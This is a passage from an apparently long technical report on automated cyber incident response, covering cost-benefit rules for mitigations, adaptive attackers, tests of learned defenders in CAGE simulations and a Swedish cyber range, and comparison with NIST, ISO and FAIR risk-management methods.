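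When q is unreliable and its plausible range crosses a threshold, there is good reason to refer the alarm to a person. A range of 0.3 to 0.6 lies wholly above 0.242, so the responder can isolate the server without asking. A range of 0.05 to 0.5 crosses that threshold, and a review is worthwhile if the information is worth more than the cost of the analyst's time and the delay. The responder also needs instructions for when nobody answers. Blocking the address in the meantime is a reasonable default for the shop, since it is better than doing nothing for every value of q in the range.

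### Attackers who observe the rule

Attackers can change q, but all these rules treat it as a fixed fact about the world, whether known or unknown. Ben-Haim makes the general point that past behaviour is an incomplete guide to future behaviour, because people act on what they know and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow. Attackers, for example, can discover a responder's policy.

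Attacks move to whatever is left unprotected. Suppose the shop has an analyst who can watch one server each night and stops any attack on it. A successful attack costs $200,000 on the customer-records server and $100,000 on the payroll server. In the past, 80% of attacks have been on customer records. If attackers keep to this pattern, watching that server every night leaves an average loss of $20,000 per attack. Once they notice and switch to payroll, every attack costs $100,000. The 80% figure was accurate when the shop measured it, but attackers had not yet seen the policy.

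Attackers can also provoke false alarms so that the defender disrupts its own business. Suppose the shop isolates its server after each of ten alarms a month, of which three are real. At an average net benefit of $24,000 per alarm, this is worth $240,000 a month. If an attacker causes eight more false alarms a month, isolating the server for them costs $30,000 each, or $240,000 in total, which cancels the benefit. The share of real alarms is then three in eighteen, or 0.167, the threshold at which isolating is no better than doing nothing.

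Updating q doesn't fully solve the problem, because the attacker still gains. The shop would stop isolating its server on such alarms, so a real attack that set off the same alarm would meet a weaker response. A better defence is to limit how much disruption the responder can cause without a person's approval, and to prefer mitigations that are quick to reverse or that mainly inconvenience the attacker.

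### Game-theoretic selection

Game theory replaces the fixed q with a prediction of how attackers would respond to each policy. The shop's analyst could watch the records server on two nights out of three, chosen at random, and the payroll server on the third. An attack on either server would then cost the shop $66,700 on average, so attackers would gain nothing by switching targets, even if they knew the proportions. No other plan guarantees a lower average loss.

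The guarantee is expensive if attackers don't adapt. If 80% of attacks still target customer records, the random plan costs $66,700 per attack, compared with $20,000 for watching the customer-records server every night. Many attacks come from programs that try every machine they can find, regardless of what the defender does. A fixed q estimated from recent data is a better guide against those attacks.

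*Simulated Penetration Testing and Mitigation Analysis* (Backes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) models a defender who moves first and an attacker who responds. Its program applies a set of fixes to a model of the network and searches for the attack most likely to succeed against the result. It looks for the fixes within a budget that minimize that attack's chance of success. Because the attacker chooses after seeing the fixes, a plan gets no credit for merely diverting attacks to another route. Each attack step has conditions, a cost and several possible outcomes. In one example, a step succeeds with probability 0.5, does nothing with probability 0.49 and crashes the target with probability 0.01.

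Much of the model comes from network scans and public vulnerability databases, but somebody has to enter the network's layout by hand. The databases don't distinguish flaws that give an attacker control of a machine from other flaws that let an attacker tamper with it, so the model assumes that all of them give control. The method allows one exchange, in which the defender fixes the network and the attacker attacks it. It can help to choose standing protections, but an automated responder would still need q to judge whether an alarm is real.

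A defender rarely knows what attackers want, so Rass and colleagues assume that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. The resulting plan limits the loss whatever the attacker's true aims, but the defender can lose more than necessary. If attackers had no interest in the shop's payroll, the shop would still lose $66,700 per attack under the random plan, but would lose nothing if it watched the records server every night.

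Their example is a network of three machines with eight routes to the target. They rate the risk as high if the attacker has two or fewer steps left and medium if three to six remain. An attacker who controls the middle machine is three steps from the target by one route and two by another, so the same position can be medium or high. Bürgin and colleagues showed that games with whole distributions as payoffs may have no equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither side would want to depart from), even when each distribution has only finitely many outcomes. The corrected method uses a weaker kind of equilibrium, which protects the defender against the worst category first but may let the attacker do better in a less severe one.

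Errors in the inputs may change which controls are chosen without much changing the expected damage. *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (Fielder, König and colleagues, 2017) used a game-theoretic model to choose among ten security controls against 13 weaknesses, and varied the uncertainty about how well the controls work from 0% to 25%. With the smallest budget, uncertainty of 20% or more shifted effort from one control to another. With larger budgets, it changed which controls the model added to a core set that stayed the same. The average expected damage, on a scale from 0 to 100, differed by no more than 2 points at the second-smallest budget and no more than 1 at higher ones. The plans that replaced each other were nearly equal in value, as options close to a decision threshold usually are.

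However, they centred the errors on their best estimates, so the experiment tests random error, not bias. If a successful attack on the shop's payroll server really cost $150,000, attackers could cause an average loss of $100,000 per attack under the two-in-three plan, compared with about $85,700 under the best random plan.

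## How automated responders have performed in tests

Lee and colleagues tested cost-based response on seven weeks of network traffic from the 1998 DARPA test. They gave each kind of attack a damage cost, for the harm it does if nobody responds, and a response cost. Where the table gives two response costs, the higher is for attacks that use more complex techniques.

| Attack | Damage cost | Response cost |
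| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking full control of a machine | 100 | 40 or 60 |
| Gaining a user's access from outside | 50 | 20 or 40 |
| Denial of service | 30 | 10 or 15 |
| Probing the network | 2 | 5 or 7 |

On these figures, their rule of responding only when the damage would cost more than the response meant acting on everything except probes.

With no response, the attacks in the test portion of the data would have cost 38,256 points. A perfect detector using this rule would have cut the total to 24,046. Six versions of the detector achieved 88% to 96% of that reduction when they followed the rule, and 71% to 79% when they responded to every attack they detected. The entire difference came from not responding to probes.

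The rule includes neither the probability of an attack (q) nor the probability that the response succeeds (s). Leaving out q did little harm, because the detectors misclassified fewer than 2 in 1,000 connections in data from the same seven weeks they had learned from. Leaving out s matters more. Lee and colleagues assumed that a response to a correctly identified attack always prevents all the damage, an assumption they call optimistic. If the response to a remote takeover worked only half the time, it would prevent an average of 50 points of damage at a cost of 60, so the responder should do nothing.

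### Simulated networks

Recorded traffic doesn't change in response to a mitigation, but in a simulation, an attacker and a defender act on the same simulated network and can respond to each other. The most widely used simulations of this kind are the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge. The attacker starts with control of one office computer in a small factory network and tries to reach the server that runs operations. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for each ordinary machine the attacker fully controls, apart from the first, and 1 point for each server. The defender also loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and 1 point for restoring a machine from a clean copy. Counting only the points lost for the machine itself,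 restoring an ordinary computer is therefore worthwhile if it keeps the attacker out for more than ten steps.

Most entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in many simulated attacks and learns to favour those that score well. Against an attacker that explored the network methodically, the best defender lost about 17 points in 100 steps and the weakest about 68. Almost all lost nothing when there was no attacker, because they never restored a machine needlessly. But the game had no ordinary users to set off false alarms, so this is weak evidence that they would avoid needless restores on a busy network.

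*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits the fourth CAGE challenge, in which a team of programs defends a business network. A defender that does nothing loses about 6,593 points per simulated attack. The two usual baselines, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, lose about 191 and 131.

Much of the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert depends on the penalty for restores. The simulator deducts a point for each restore, a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables don't mention. It makes up 41% of KEEP's loss. In a direct comparison on the same simulated attacks, KEEP lost 51 points more than H-MARL Expert, and 40 of those were for extra restores. If neither defender changed its behaviour, the gap would shrink to about 11 points without the penalty and exceed 400 with a penalty of ten points per restore.

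The simulator also penalizes restores that it never carries out. A restore takes five steps, and the simulator silently discards any order that reaches a program still busy with an earlier one. Rice and colleagues added a simple rule that ordered extra restores during a more damaging attack. The simulator carried out 60.5% of these orders for KEEP and 35.8% for H-MARL Expert. Waiting until the program was free improved KEEP's score by 173 points and H-MARL Expert's by 316. Estimating s from the number of orders given would have underestimated how well restoring works.

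Chance also affects the scores. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and this randomness accounts for about 89% of the variation in its results. An average over 100 simulated attacks has a standard error of about 6.3 points, more than the 4.65 points between the top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard.

### A test on a Swedish cyber range

A cyber range runs real operating systems and security software on virtual machines that serve an imaginary organisation. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used one belonging to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The test network had 37 machines and imitated an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and pays salaries.

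An automated attack program had two hours to break into as many machines as it could. In the narrow version of the attack, it ignored machines off the fastest route to the payroll server. In the wide version, it chose its targets more randomly and could use more techniques. In some runs, simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites.

Every 30 seconds, an automated defender could wait, switch off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. It had no command to undo either mitigation. An outside party had rated the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each type of machine from 1 to 5, and these ratings determined the cost of each 30-second step:

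cost = confidentiality + integrity, for every machine the attacker controls, + availability, for every machine switched off

Blocking a machine carries a penalty of half its availability rating. The payroll server is rated 2 for confidentiality, 5 for integrity and 5 for availability. The penalty is 7 points a step when an attacker controls it (confidentiality plus integrity), 5 when it is switched off and 2.5 when it is blocked. If blocking always kept the attacker out and had no effect on other machines, it would be worthwhile when the chance of a takeover was above 2.5 / 7, or about 0.36. For the file server, rated 2, 2 and 4, the threshold is 0.5, and switching it off carries the same penalty as losing it to the attacker.

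Nyberg and colleagues compared four automated policies over 134 runs. One did nothing. A rule-based responder applied the matching mitigation whenever an alert indicated an attack on a machine. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. For one of these, the simulator also produced false alerts and missed attacks, each at a rate of 1%. Five people with experience reading security logs did the same task, three against the narrow attack and two against the wide one.

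The table gives the average costs with simulated staff present. Each pair lists the loss from the attack, then the disruption cost.

| Defender | Narrow attack | Total | Wide attack | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 2,883 + 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 + 0 | 10,875 |
| Rule-based | 1,479 + 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 + 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned without false alerts | 1,435 + 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 + 12,456 | 14,270 |
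| Learned with false alerts | 1,655 + 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 + 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 + 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 + 1,069 | 2,875 |

Against the narrow attack, every automated responder caused more disruption than the loss it prevented. The best one, which had been trained with false alerts, prevented 1,228 points of loss but caused 4,157 points of disruption, for a net benefit of −2,929. Even the three people did no better on average than doing nothing, although one achieved a total of 2,372.

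The wide attack threatened much more, so there was more to gain from stopping it. The best learned responder achieved a net benefit of 2,278, compared with 8,000 for the human responders. The rule-based responder prevented more loss than the best learned one, but it caused so much disruption that doing nothing would have been better.

### Why false alerts cost so much

Nyberg and colleagues also ran the network without an attacker or a defender. On average, each sign of attack that the responders watched for still appeared in 1.7% of the 30-second steps, or 3.3% with simulated staff. A two-hour run has 240 steps, so at 3.3% a sign would appear falsely about eight times. A responder that acts on the first alert will almost always act needlessly, and in this test it could not undo the action. Blocking all 16 office computers for the full two hours would cause 16 × 2.5 × 240 = 9,600 points of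 disruption, about as much as the rule-based responder did.

During the narrow attack, having staff present raised the total cost of the three active responders by 80% to 109%. During the wide attack, it raised their total cost by only 5% to 14%, probably because the attack program was already scanning the office computers and setting off similar alerts.

The two learned responders behaved differently depending on whether their training included false alerts. The one trained without them let the attacker do the least damage but caused the most disruption. The one trained with them waited 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the other. Its false-alert rate in training was only 1%, less than a third of the rate on the network with staff, and a more realistic rate might have made it more cautious about acting.

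The human responders were best at recognising false alerts, but some of their advantage may have come from better information. They could look through the security software's own dashboard, while the automated responders received a simplified summary of the alerts. The researchers had designed this summary to miss as few attacks as possible, which led to more false alerts.

### How far the results can be trusted

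The best learned responder's advantage against the wide attack is uncertain. With staff present, its total cost had a standard deviation of 4,745 points. Each automated policy had about 30 runs, divided among four combinations of attack and staff, so the responder's average cost here probably comes from seven or eight runs. Its 2,278-point advantage over doing nothing is therefore only about 1.3 standard errors. It had a similar advantage in the runs without staff, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The responder's poor result against the narrow attack is much more certain, because the standard deviation there was only 694.

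The ranking also depends on how the organisation weighs stolen or altered data against lost availability. Nyberg and colleagues recalculated the totals with different weights and report that attack losses would have to count roughly 30% more for any automated responder to be worthwhile against the narrow attack. That figure matches only the runs without staff. With staff, attack losses would have to count 3.4 times as much (4,157 / 1,228). Against the wide attack, the best learned responder would still beat doing nothing if attack losses counted almost 30% less. These figures apply only to the responders tested, because a responder trained with different weights would behave differently.

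Every run included an attack, so the test did not measure the disruption a responder causes when there is no attack. During the narrow attack, the simulated staff added 2,616 points to the best learned responder's disruption cost. If false alerts added the same amount in two hours without an attack, the responder would do better than no responder only if the wide attack occurred in more than 53% of all two-hour periods. Few organisations are under attack that often, so an organisation would need good evidence of an attack before switching the responder on.

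None of the responders calculated the net benefit, q × s × B − C. The learned ones chose actions that had scored well in training and produced no separate estimates of the attack probability or the success probability. The results therefore can't show which estimate was wrong when a responder acted needlessly, or how well a responder using the net-benefit rule would have done.

The test also used only one network and one attack program. Removing up to three machines made no significant difference to the results, which suggests that the learned responders can handle small changes in a network. Five people are too few to show how well analysts do in general, particularly those with many other alarms to handle.

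Nyberg and colleagues list several mishaps that a simulation would probably have missed. Commands sometimes failed because the security software's queues were full, although the scoring assumed that every command worked. The first version of the blocking command also cut off the machine's alerts, so the defender could no longer monitor it. The simulated staff switched machines back on after the defender had switched them off, until the researchers stopped them. The attack program malfunctioned for a time, and the researchers thought the responders were stopping it. They found the fault only when they compared the responders with doing nothing. After that, they began each day with a run that had no defender.

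### Changing a responder's priorities

A learned responder's priorities come from its training, so an organisation that changes the priority it gives availability may have to retrain it. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested a way to avoid retraining on a modified version of the second CAGE challenge. They added priority servers, whose loss would harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, but left them out of the ordinary score, so training did not reward the responder for protecting them.

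At each step, the method mixes two sets of probabilities for choosing an action:

probability of an action = (1 − α) × its probability under the trained policy + α × its probability under a policy that protects the chosen priority

The responder behaves as trained when α is 0 and acts only on the chosen priority when α is 1. An adaptive version keeps α at 0 until an attacker disrupts a priority server, then switches it to 1.

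The table gives the results when the priority was availability and the attacker searched the network for priority servers. The network cost excludes those servers, and the damage score covers only them.

| Defender | Network cost, 16 machines | Damage score | Network cost, 46 machines | Damage score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor only | 3,199 | 0.61 | 8,343 | 0.56 |
| Trained policy alone | 588 | 0.61 | 2,102 | 0.59 |
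| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 1,947 | 0.15 | 11,627 | 0.14 |
| Adaptive | 1,842 | 0.08 | 11,206 | 0.08 |
| Trained again for availability | 1,146 | 0.01 | 2,974 | 0.48 |

The adaptive responder protected the priority servers on both networks, but on the larger one it neglected the other machines so badly that their cost score was higher than with monitoring alone. Each 0.01 reduction in the damage score added about 24 points to the other machines' cost score on the small network and about 179 on the larger one. The study doesn't combine the two scores, so it doesn't show whether either trade-off was worthwhile.

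Network cost was lower when the responder protected other priorities. With confidentiality as the priority on the larger network, the adaptive responder had a network cost of 3,264 and a damage score of 0.31. The trained responder again did best on the small network, but it gave the priority servers little protection on the larger one.

The adaptive version also reacts late, because it switches only after the attacker has disrupted a priority server. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest switching at the first signs of a break-in. That would protect the servers sooner but make the responder more sensitive to false alarms.

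### Planning mitigations on a budget

Some tests concern mitigations that an organisation chooses before any alarm. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (Huff, Dale and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that selects a set of mitigations for a planning period, such as a month. People then check the plan and carry it out. Each mitigation uses part of a fixed budget, and the same mitigation uses more of the budget in an organisation with weaker security practices.

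In the simulation, ten attackers try to get past the chosen mitigations, using sequences of techniques based on records of real attacks. The defender wins if all ten run out of resources and loses if any of them causes serious harm. Huff and colleagues compared their learned planner with an optimisation program. For each mitigation, this program multiplies the relevance of every attack technique by the probability that the mitigation stops it, and adds up the results. It then finds the set of mitigations within the budget that has the highest total. This resembles summing q × s, but leaves out the size of the loss.

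The learned planner won 37.5% of 1,000 simulated periods and the optimisation program won 33.9%. If the ten attackers succeed or fail independently, the planner stopped each attacker about 91% of the time and the program about 90%. In another set of 7,000 periods, the win rates were 2.6% and 1.8%. The researchers also trained five versions of the planner with one training setting changed. Four won less often than the optimisation program and one won equally often, so the planner's small advantage depends on how they trained it.

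Cost has very little weight in the score. The penalty for spending the whole budget is 1% of the penalty for losing, so spending it all is worthwhile if that lowers the chance of losing by more than one percentage point. The test therefore measures how well the planner stops attackers within a budget, but it barely measures whether the mitigations are worth their cost.

Huff and colleagues also produced plans for two American school districts. Both plans included dividing the network, blocking suspicious behaviour on individual computers, training users and restricting changes to Windows settings. One also included rules for using accounts. The researchers did not measure whether either plan prevented an attack.

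### From simulation to real networks

Researchers can repeat a simulated attack thousands of times and change one thing at a time. This makes simulation a good way to test whether a responder follows its objective and how its choices change when a mitigation's disruption cost rises. Simulation can't establish the true values of q, s, B or C, because the designers choose the values it uses. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) points out that the simulator behind the CAGE Challenges represents machines only as sets of variables and offers fewer actions than human defenders have.

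A responder can also learn the peculiarities of its simulator, a risk that *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) emphasises. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved automated attackers between platforms without retraining them. The attackers did as well as before when the platforms were closely matched, but in another case their win rate fell from 60.5% to 45.2%. The size of the drop may differ for defenders, but they face the same problem when alerts and actions work differently on a new network.

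A cyber range can reveal failed commands, missing alerts and the disruption caused by real security software. Each run takes hours, which limits how many can be done. The designers still choose the attacks, staff behaviour and the value of each machine. The Swedish test could measure how often false alerts occurred on its own network, but not how often a real organisation is attacked.

Only deployment can show the real base rate and what disruption costs a business. Many organisations already use fixed rules that isolate or rebuild a machine when a known sign of attack appears. Rice and colleagues know of no responder in everyday use whose policy came from reinforcement learning. The tests of ADEPTS and the language-model planners also used simulated or recorded attacks. Microsoft's account of its automatic device isolation at QNET describes a single success.

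Even in deployment, a company sees only what happened after the mitigation it chose. It could first let the responder record its choices without carrying them out, which would show how many false alarms the responder would have acted on. To measure s, the company would have to respond differently to similar alarms. It could limit this to alarms close to an action threshold, where choosing the wrong mitigation does little harm.

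For example, the online shop could choose at random between blocking the address and isolating the server whenever q, the probability that the alarm is real, is about 0.24. Over 200 such alarms, about 48 would be real, or 24 for each mitigation. If the shop's estimates are right, isolating the server would stop about 22 of 24 attacks, and blocking the address would stop about 7. Since one shop might wait years for 48 real attacks, several companies would probably have to pool their results.

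## Comparison with conventional risk management

Organisations usually decide how to handle security risks long before a security alert. Following standards, staff list possible attacks, rate the severity of each and choose protections, often once a year. These methods use some of the same inputs as the net-benefit rule, but organisations also use them to decide who may make decisions and how much risk to accept.

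### What the standards ask for

*Special Publication 800-30*, a widely used guide from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and its impact, which is the harm it would do. To rate the likelihood of an attack, staff first judge how likely someone is to start it, given the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets. They then judge how likely the attack is to do harm once begun, and combine the two ratings. Each rating covers a stated period, such as the next six months. NIST explains that the result is a score based on evidence and judgement, not a likelihood in the statistical sense.

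The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, whose fourth edition the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022 (ISO, 2022). Under this standard, organisations also assess likelihood and consequences, then compare the level of risk with criteria they have set. They then choose whether to add protections or to avoid, share or accept the risk. The owner of the risk approves the treatment plan, and someone must formally accept any remaining risk. According to ISO27001security, a website about these standards, organisations should review their risks and treatments regularly and whenever something changes.

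When the online shop's alarm sounds, doing nothing accepts the risk, and shutting the shop avoids most of it. Blocking the address and isolating the server are protections. Sharing the risk usually means insurance, which the shop has to buy before the alarm, but having it can change which response the shop chooses afterwards. If an insurer would pay 80% of the $200,000 loss, the shop would lose only $40,000. The shop's net benefit would then be −$19,200 from isolating and $2,600 from blocking, so it would block. For the shop and insurer together, isolating is still $7,000 better than blocking. The insurer therefore has a reason to pay part of the disruption cost or to write response rules into the policy.

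*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is a rewrite of NIST's 2012 guidance on responding to attacks. In 2012, they write, incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new guide makes response part of overall risk management. Under the guide, an organisation should state its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it is willing to accept, and its policy should name who may disconnect or shut down equipment. Senior leaders may keep the most disruptive decisions for themselves, such as shutting down a critical service.

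Several of the guide's recommendations resemble inputs to the net-benefit rule. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival and suggest prioritising them by factors such as the importance of the affected system, how far the attacker has got and how easily the organisation could recover. They advise staff to consider how disruptive recovery work would be before starting it. They also suggest letting software carry out some containment, such as moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, as long as people can choose containment measures too. The guide gives no formula for combining these factors, so two organisations could both follow it and respond to the shop's alarm in opposite ways.

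### The shop's alarm in a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table that combines a likelihood rating and an impact rating into a level of risk. NIST offers this one as a starting point for organisations to adapt. The numbers are NIST's corresponding ranges on a 100-point scale.

| Likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
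| Very high (96–100) | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| High (80–95) | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Moderate (21–79) | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low (5–20) | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Very low (0–4) | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

If the shop reads the scale as percentages, its q of 0.3 is a moderate likelihood. NIST's example of a moderate impact is a "significant financial loss", which could describe a $200,000 loss for the national retailer that owns the shop. The alarm is therefore a moderate risk. It would get the same rating at any q from 0.21 to 0.79, a range that includes the threshold of 0.242 between blocking the address and isolating the server.

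The risk rating describes only the attack, so it leaves out a mitigation's probability of success, s, and its disruption cost, C. Staff can account for s by rating the risk that would remain after each mitigation.

| Option | Remaining chance of the loss | Remaining risk | Disruption cost | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 30% | Moderate | $0 | $0 |
| Block one address | 21% | Moderate | $1,000 | +$17,000 |
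| Isolate the server | 3% | Very low | $30,000 | +$24,000 |
| Shut the shop | 0.3% | Very low | $80,000 | −$20,600 |

The categories make blocking look useless because the risk stays in the same category, although blocking is worth $17,000. They also make isolating and shutting down look equally good, although shutting down costs $50,000 more. They distort the value of improvements too. Cutting the chance of the loss from 21% to 20% lowers the rating and saves $2,000 on average, while cutting it from 79% to 21% leaves the rating unchanged and saves $116,000. NIST warns that risks on the border between two categories can have a significant effect on priorities, and recommends gathering as much information about them as practical.

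Staff could rate the disruption as a second risk. Isolating the server is certain to cost the shop $30,000, which might count as a low impact and so a low risk. The shop would then have a moderate risk of attack and a low risk of disruption, but it couldn't subtract one rating from the other. In NIST's process, the organisation compares costs and benefits in a later step, when it chooses its response.

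NIST's method for combining likelihoods adds another distortion. The likelihood that the shop is under attack is moderate, and the likelihood that an unstopped attack does harm is very high, because harm is almost certain. NIST's table combines these into high, which corresponds to 80–95 on the scale, although the chance of harm is still at most 30%. The retailer's risk stays moderate either way, but the risk would rise from moderate to high for a family business that rated the same loss as a high impact. An automated responder therefore can't use such a score as its q.

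A risk appetite defined as a maximum rating can also lead to poor choices. Suppose the retailer accepts only risks rated low or very low. Blocking the address leaves the risk moderate, so the retailer would have to isolate the server even if isolation cost $100,000 and had a net benefit of −$46,000. At a q of 0.04, the retailer could ignore the alarm under the same policy, although blocking the address would be worth $1,400.

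### Cox's criticisms and the case for matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the main objections to these tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, so it may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs. It can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If less likely events tend to be more damaging, such mistakes can be common enough that choosing at random would do better. Cox also argued that people disagree about which category a risk belongs in, and that the ratings are a poor guide to spending.

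NIST's matrix can produce the second kind of mistake. Suppose a company rates losses from $50,000 to $500,000 as moderate impact and losses from $500,000 to $5 million as high impact.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of designs | 0.20 | $4,500,000 | $900,000 | Low |
| Fraudulent refunds | 0.21 | $60,000 | $12,600 | Moderate |
| Website outage | 0.80 | $600,000 | $480,000 | High |

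The theft has the largest expected loss and the lowest rating. Risk aversion can't justify this ranking, because a risk-averse owner would give the theft even more weight than its expected loss suggests.

One of Cox's minimum requirements was that every risk in the top category should have a larger expected loss than every risk in the bottom one. NIST's matrix meets this requirement with the company's loss categories, since a risk rated very high has an expected loss of at least $4 million and one rated very low has less than $50,000. The mistakes occur in the middle categories, where an organisation probably has most of its difficult choices.

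Ratings can also misdirect a budget when attacks share steps. *Risk-based Selection of Mitigation Strategies for Cybersecurity of Electric Power Systems* (2019) examines a method from the Electric Power Research Institute, which advises power companies. Analysts score each threat from 0 to 9 on a list of criteria, add up the scores and place the total in a matrix. The company then pays for protections against the highest-rated threats until the money runs out. The paper questions whether an asset open to the public is nine times as accessible as a guarded one, and whether points for public safety can be added to points for long-term economic damage.

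In the paper's example, obtaining the credentials for disconnecting customers is a step in two attacks on electricity meters, although the second attack can also succeed without it. A list of separate threats does not show that protecting those credentials would help against both. Suppose a company has $100,000 to spend. Its top-rated threat has an expected loss of $150,000, and removing it would cost the whole budget. Three lower-rated threats have expected losses of $80,000 each, and a single $100,000 protection would stop a step that all three need. Working down the list would prevent $150,000 of expected loss, while the shared protection would prevent $240,000.

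The paper's alternative joins the attacks into one network of probabilities and compares whole sets of protections. It keeps the affordable sets that are Pareto-efficient when each kind of harm counts separately, then counts how many of them include each protection. A protection that appears in all of them is a safe purchase even if managers disagree about how to weigh safety against money.

Supporters of matrices value them mainly as a way to organise a discussion. A sales manager and a security analyst can both point to a cell and explain why they disagree, which is harder with a probability model that only the analyst understands. The finished matrix also records what the managers knew and which risks they accepted. NIST considers ratings in words useful for communicating with decision-makers, and advises assessors to write down the reason for each one. It also warns that calculations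 lose much of their rigour when they contain hidden personal judgements, and that they can take more expert time than they are worth.

This defence is convincing for a meeting about a hundred possible risks, most of which nobody will analyse further. It doesn't justify using the ratings to choose between blocking an address and isolating a server. The shop can show its managers a matrix and still give the responder dollar figures. Cox called for caution in using matrices and a careful explanation of the judgements behind them, not a complete ban.

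### Annual loss and FAIR

Quantitative security risk management usually starts with the annualised loss expectancy, which is the expected number of losses in a year multiplied by the average loss. If a flood of traffic takes a website down twice a year and each outage costs $29,000, the annualised loss expectancy is $58,000.

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) breaks this number into parts that are easier to estimate. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* uses the example of attackers flooding a website with traffic. The analyst estimates how often attackers will try this and the probability that an attempt will cause downtime. Ten attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of success, would cause two outages a year on average. The analyst estimates the size of the loss separately.

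The division makes it easier to see what a protection would do. If a traffic filter cut an attack's chance of success from 20% to 5%, the filter's success probability would be 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. It would prevent 1.5 outages a year, saving $43,500. If it cost $20,000 a year, including losses from turning away legitimate visitors, its net benefit would be $23,500.

FAIR analysts usually enter ranges instead of single figures and simulate many possible years to show how much losses could vary. If outages occur independently at an average rate of two a year, about one year in seven has none and one in nineteen has at least five, costing $145,000 or more. A manager deciding how much cash to keep in reserve needs those figures as well as the average.

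To calculate q, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack, an automated responder needs both the analyst's yearly attack rate and the detector's record. If the shop expects ten real attacks a year, all of which set off an alarm, and its detector also raises ninety false alarms, the average q is 0.1. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 0.18 without changing the yearly risk.

### Gordon and Loeb's 37% bound

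In 2002, the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb studied the separate question of how much an organisation should spend on security in total. In their model, a company faces a breach with probability v that would cost L, so its expected loss is vL. Spending z on security lowers the probability, and the company chooses the z that minimises the sum of z and the remaining expected loss. They showed that, for two broad families of formulas linking spending to breach probability, the best z is at most 1/e (about 37%) of vL.

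A simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose spending reduces the breach probability exponentially, to v × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The total cost is

vL × e^(−kz) + z

This is lowest when one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Let x be the expected loss prevented by each of the very first dollars, which equals k × vL. If x is above 1, the best spending, as a share of vL, is

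ln(x) / x

The share reaches its maximum of 1/e, or about 37%, when x is e (about 2.72). It falls to 23% when x is 10 and 5% when x is 100, because highly effective security requires little spending. The 37% figure is therefore an upper limit rather than a recommended share.

Gordon and Loeb's bound on security spending depends on returns diminishing quickly enough. If every dollar prevented $1.05 of expected loss until no risk was left, a company should remove all of the risk, which would cost about 95% of the expected loss. This case breaks their assumptions because returns stay constant and the risk reaches zero. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the best spending can reach half of the expected loss even under their general assumptions, and nearly all of it if those assumptions are relaxed slightly.

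The bound also fails for measures that an organisation can't adopt in part, such as isolating a server. At q = 0.3, the shop's expected loss is $60,000, and 37% of that is about $22,000. Isolating the server costs $30,000 but is still the best choice, with a net benefit of $24,000. A responder that capped its disruption cost at 37% of the expected loss would wrongly block the address instead.

### A yearly budget and a decision made in seconds

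A yearly decision includes costs that no longer matter when an alarm sounds. Suppose the software that lets the shop isolate its server costs $100,000 a year. If each isolation yields, on average, a net benefit of $24,000 over doing nothing, the software pays for itself with five isolations a year but not with four. Once the shop has bought the software, the $100,000 should not influence how it responds to any single alarm.

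The yearly decision can also change the responder's inputs. Suppose a spare server would let the shop keep taking orders during an isolation, reducing C from $30,000 to $5,000. On an alarm with a q of 0.3, this saves $25,000. The threshold between blocking and isolating also falls from 0.242 to 0.033. On an alarm with a q of 0.1, the shop could now isolate for a net benefit of $13,000, up from the $5,000 net benefit of blocking, previously its best option. A budget based on last year's isolations would miss this $8,000 gain, because the shop did not isolate on such alarms last year.

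*Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015) compares three ways to divide a fixed budget among protections. The first treats the decision as a knapsack problem, choosing the best set of items that fits within a limit. It picks one level of each protection, such as occasional or continuous scanning for flaws. The second is a single large game in which the defender chooses among all affordable combinations and an attacker chooses a target. The third, a hybrid, solves a small game for each protection to find the best way of using it, then uses the knapsack method to fit the results into the budget.

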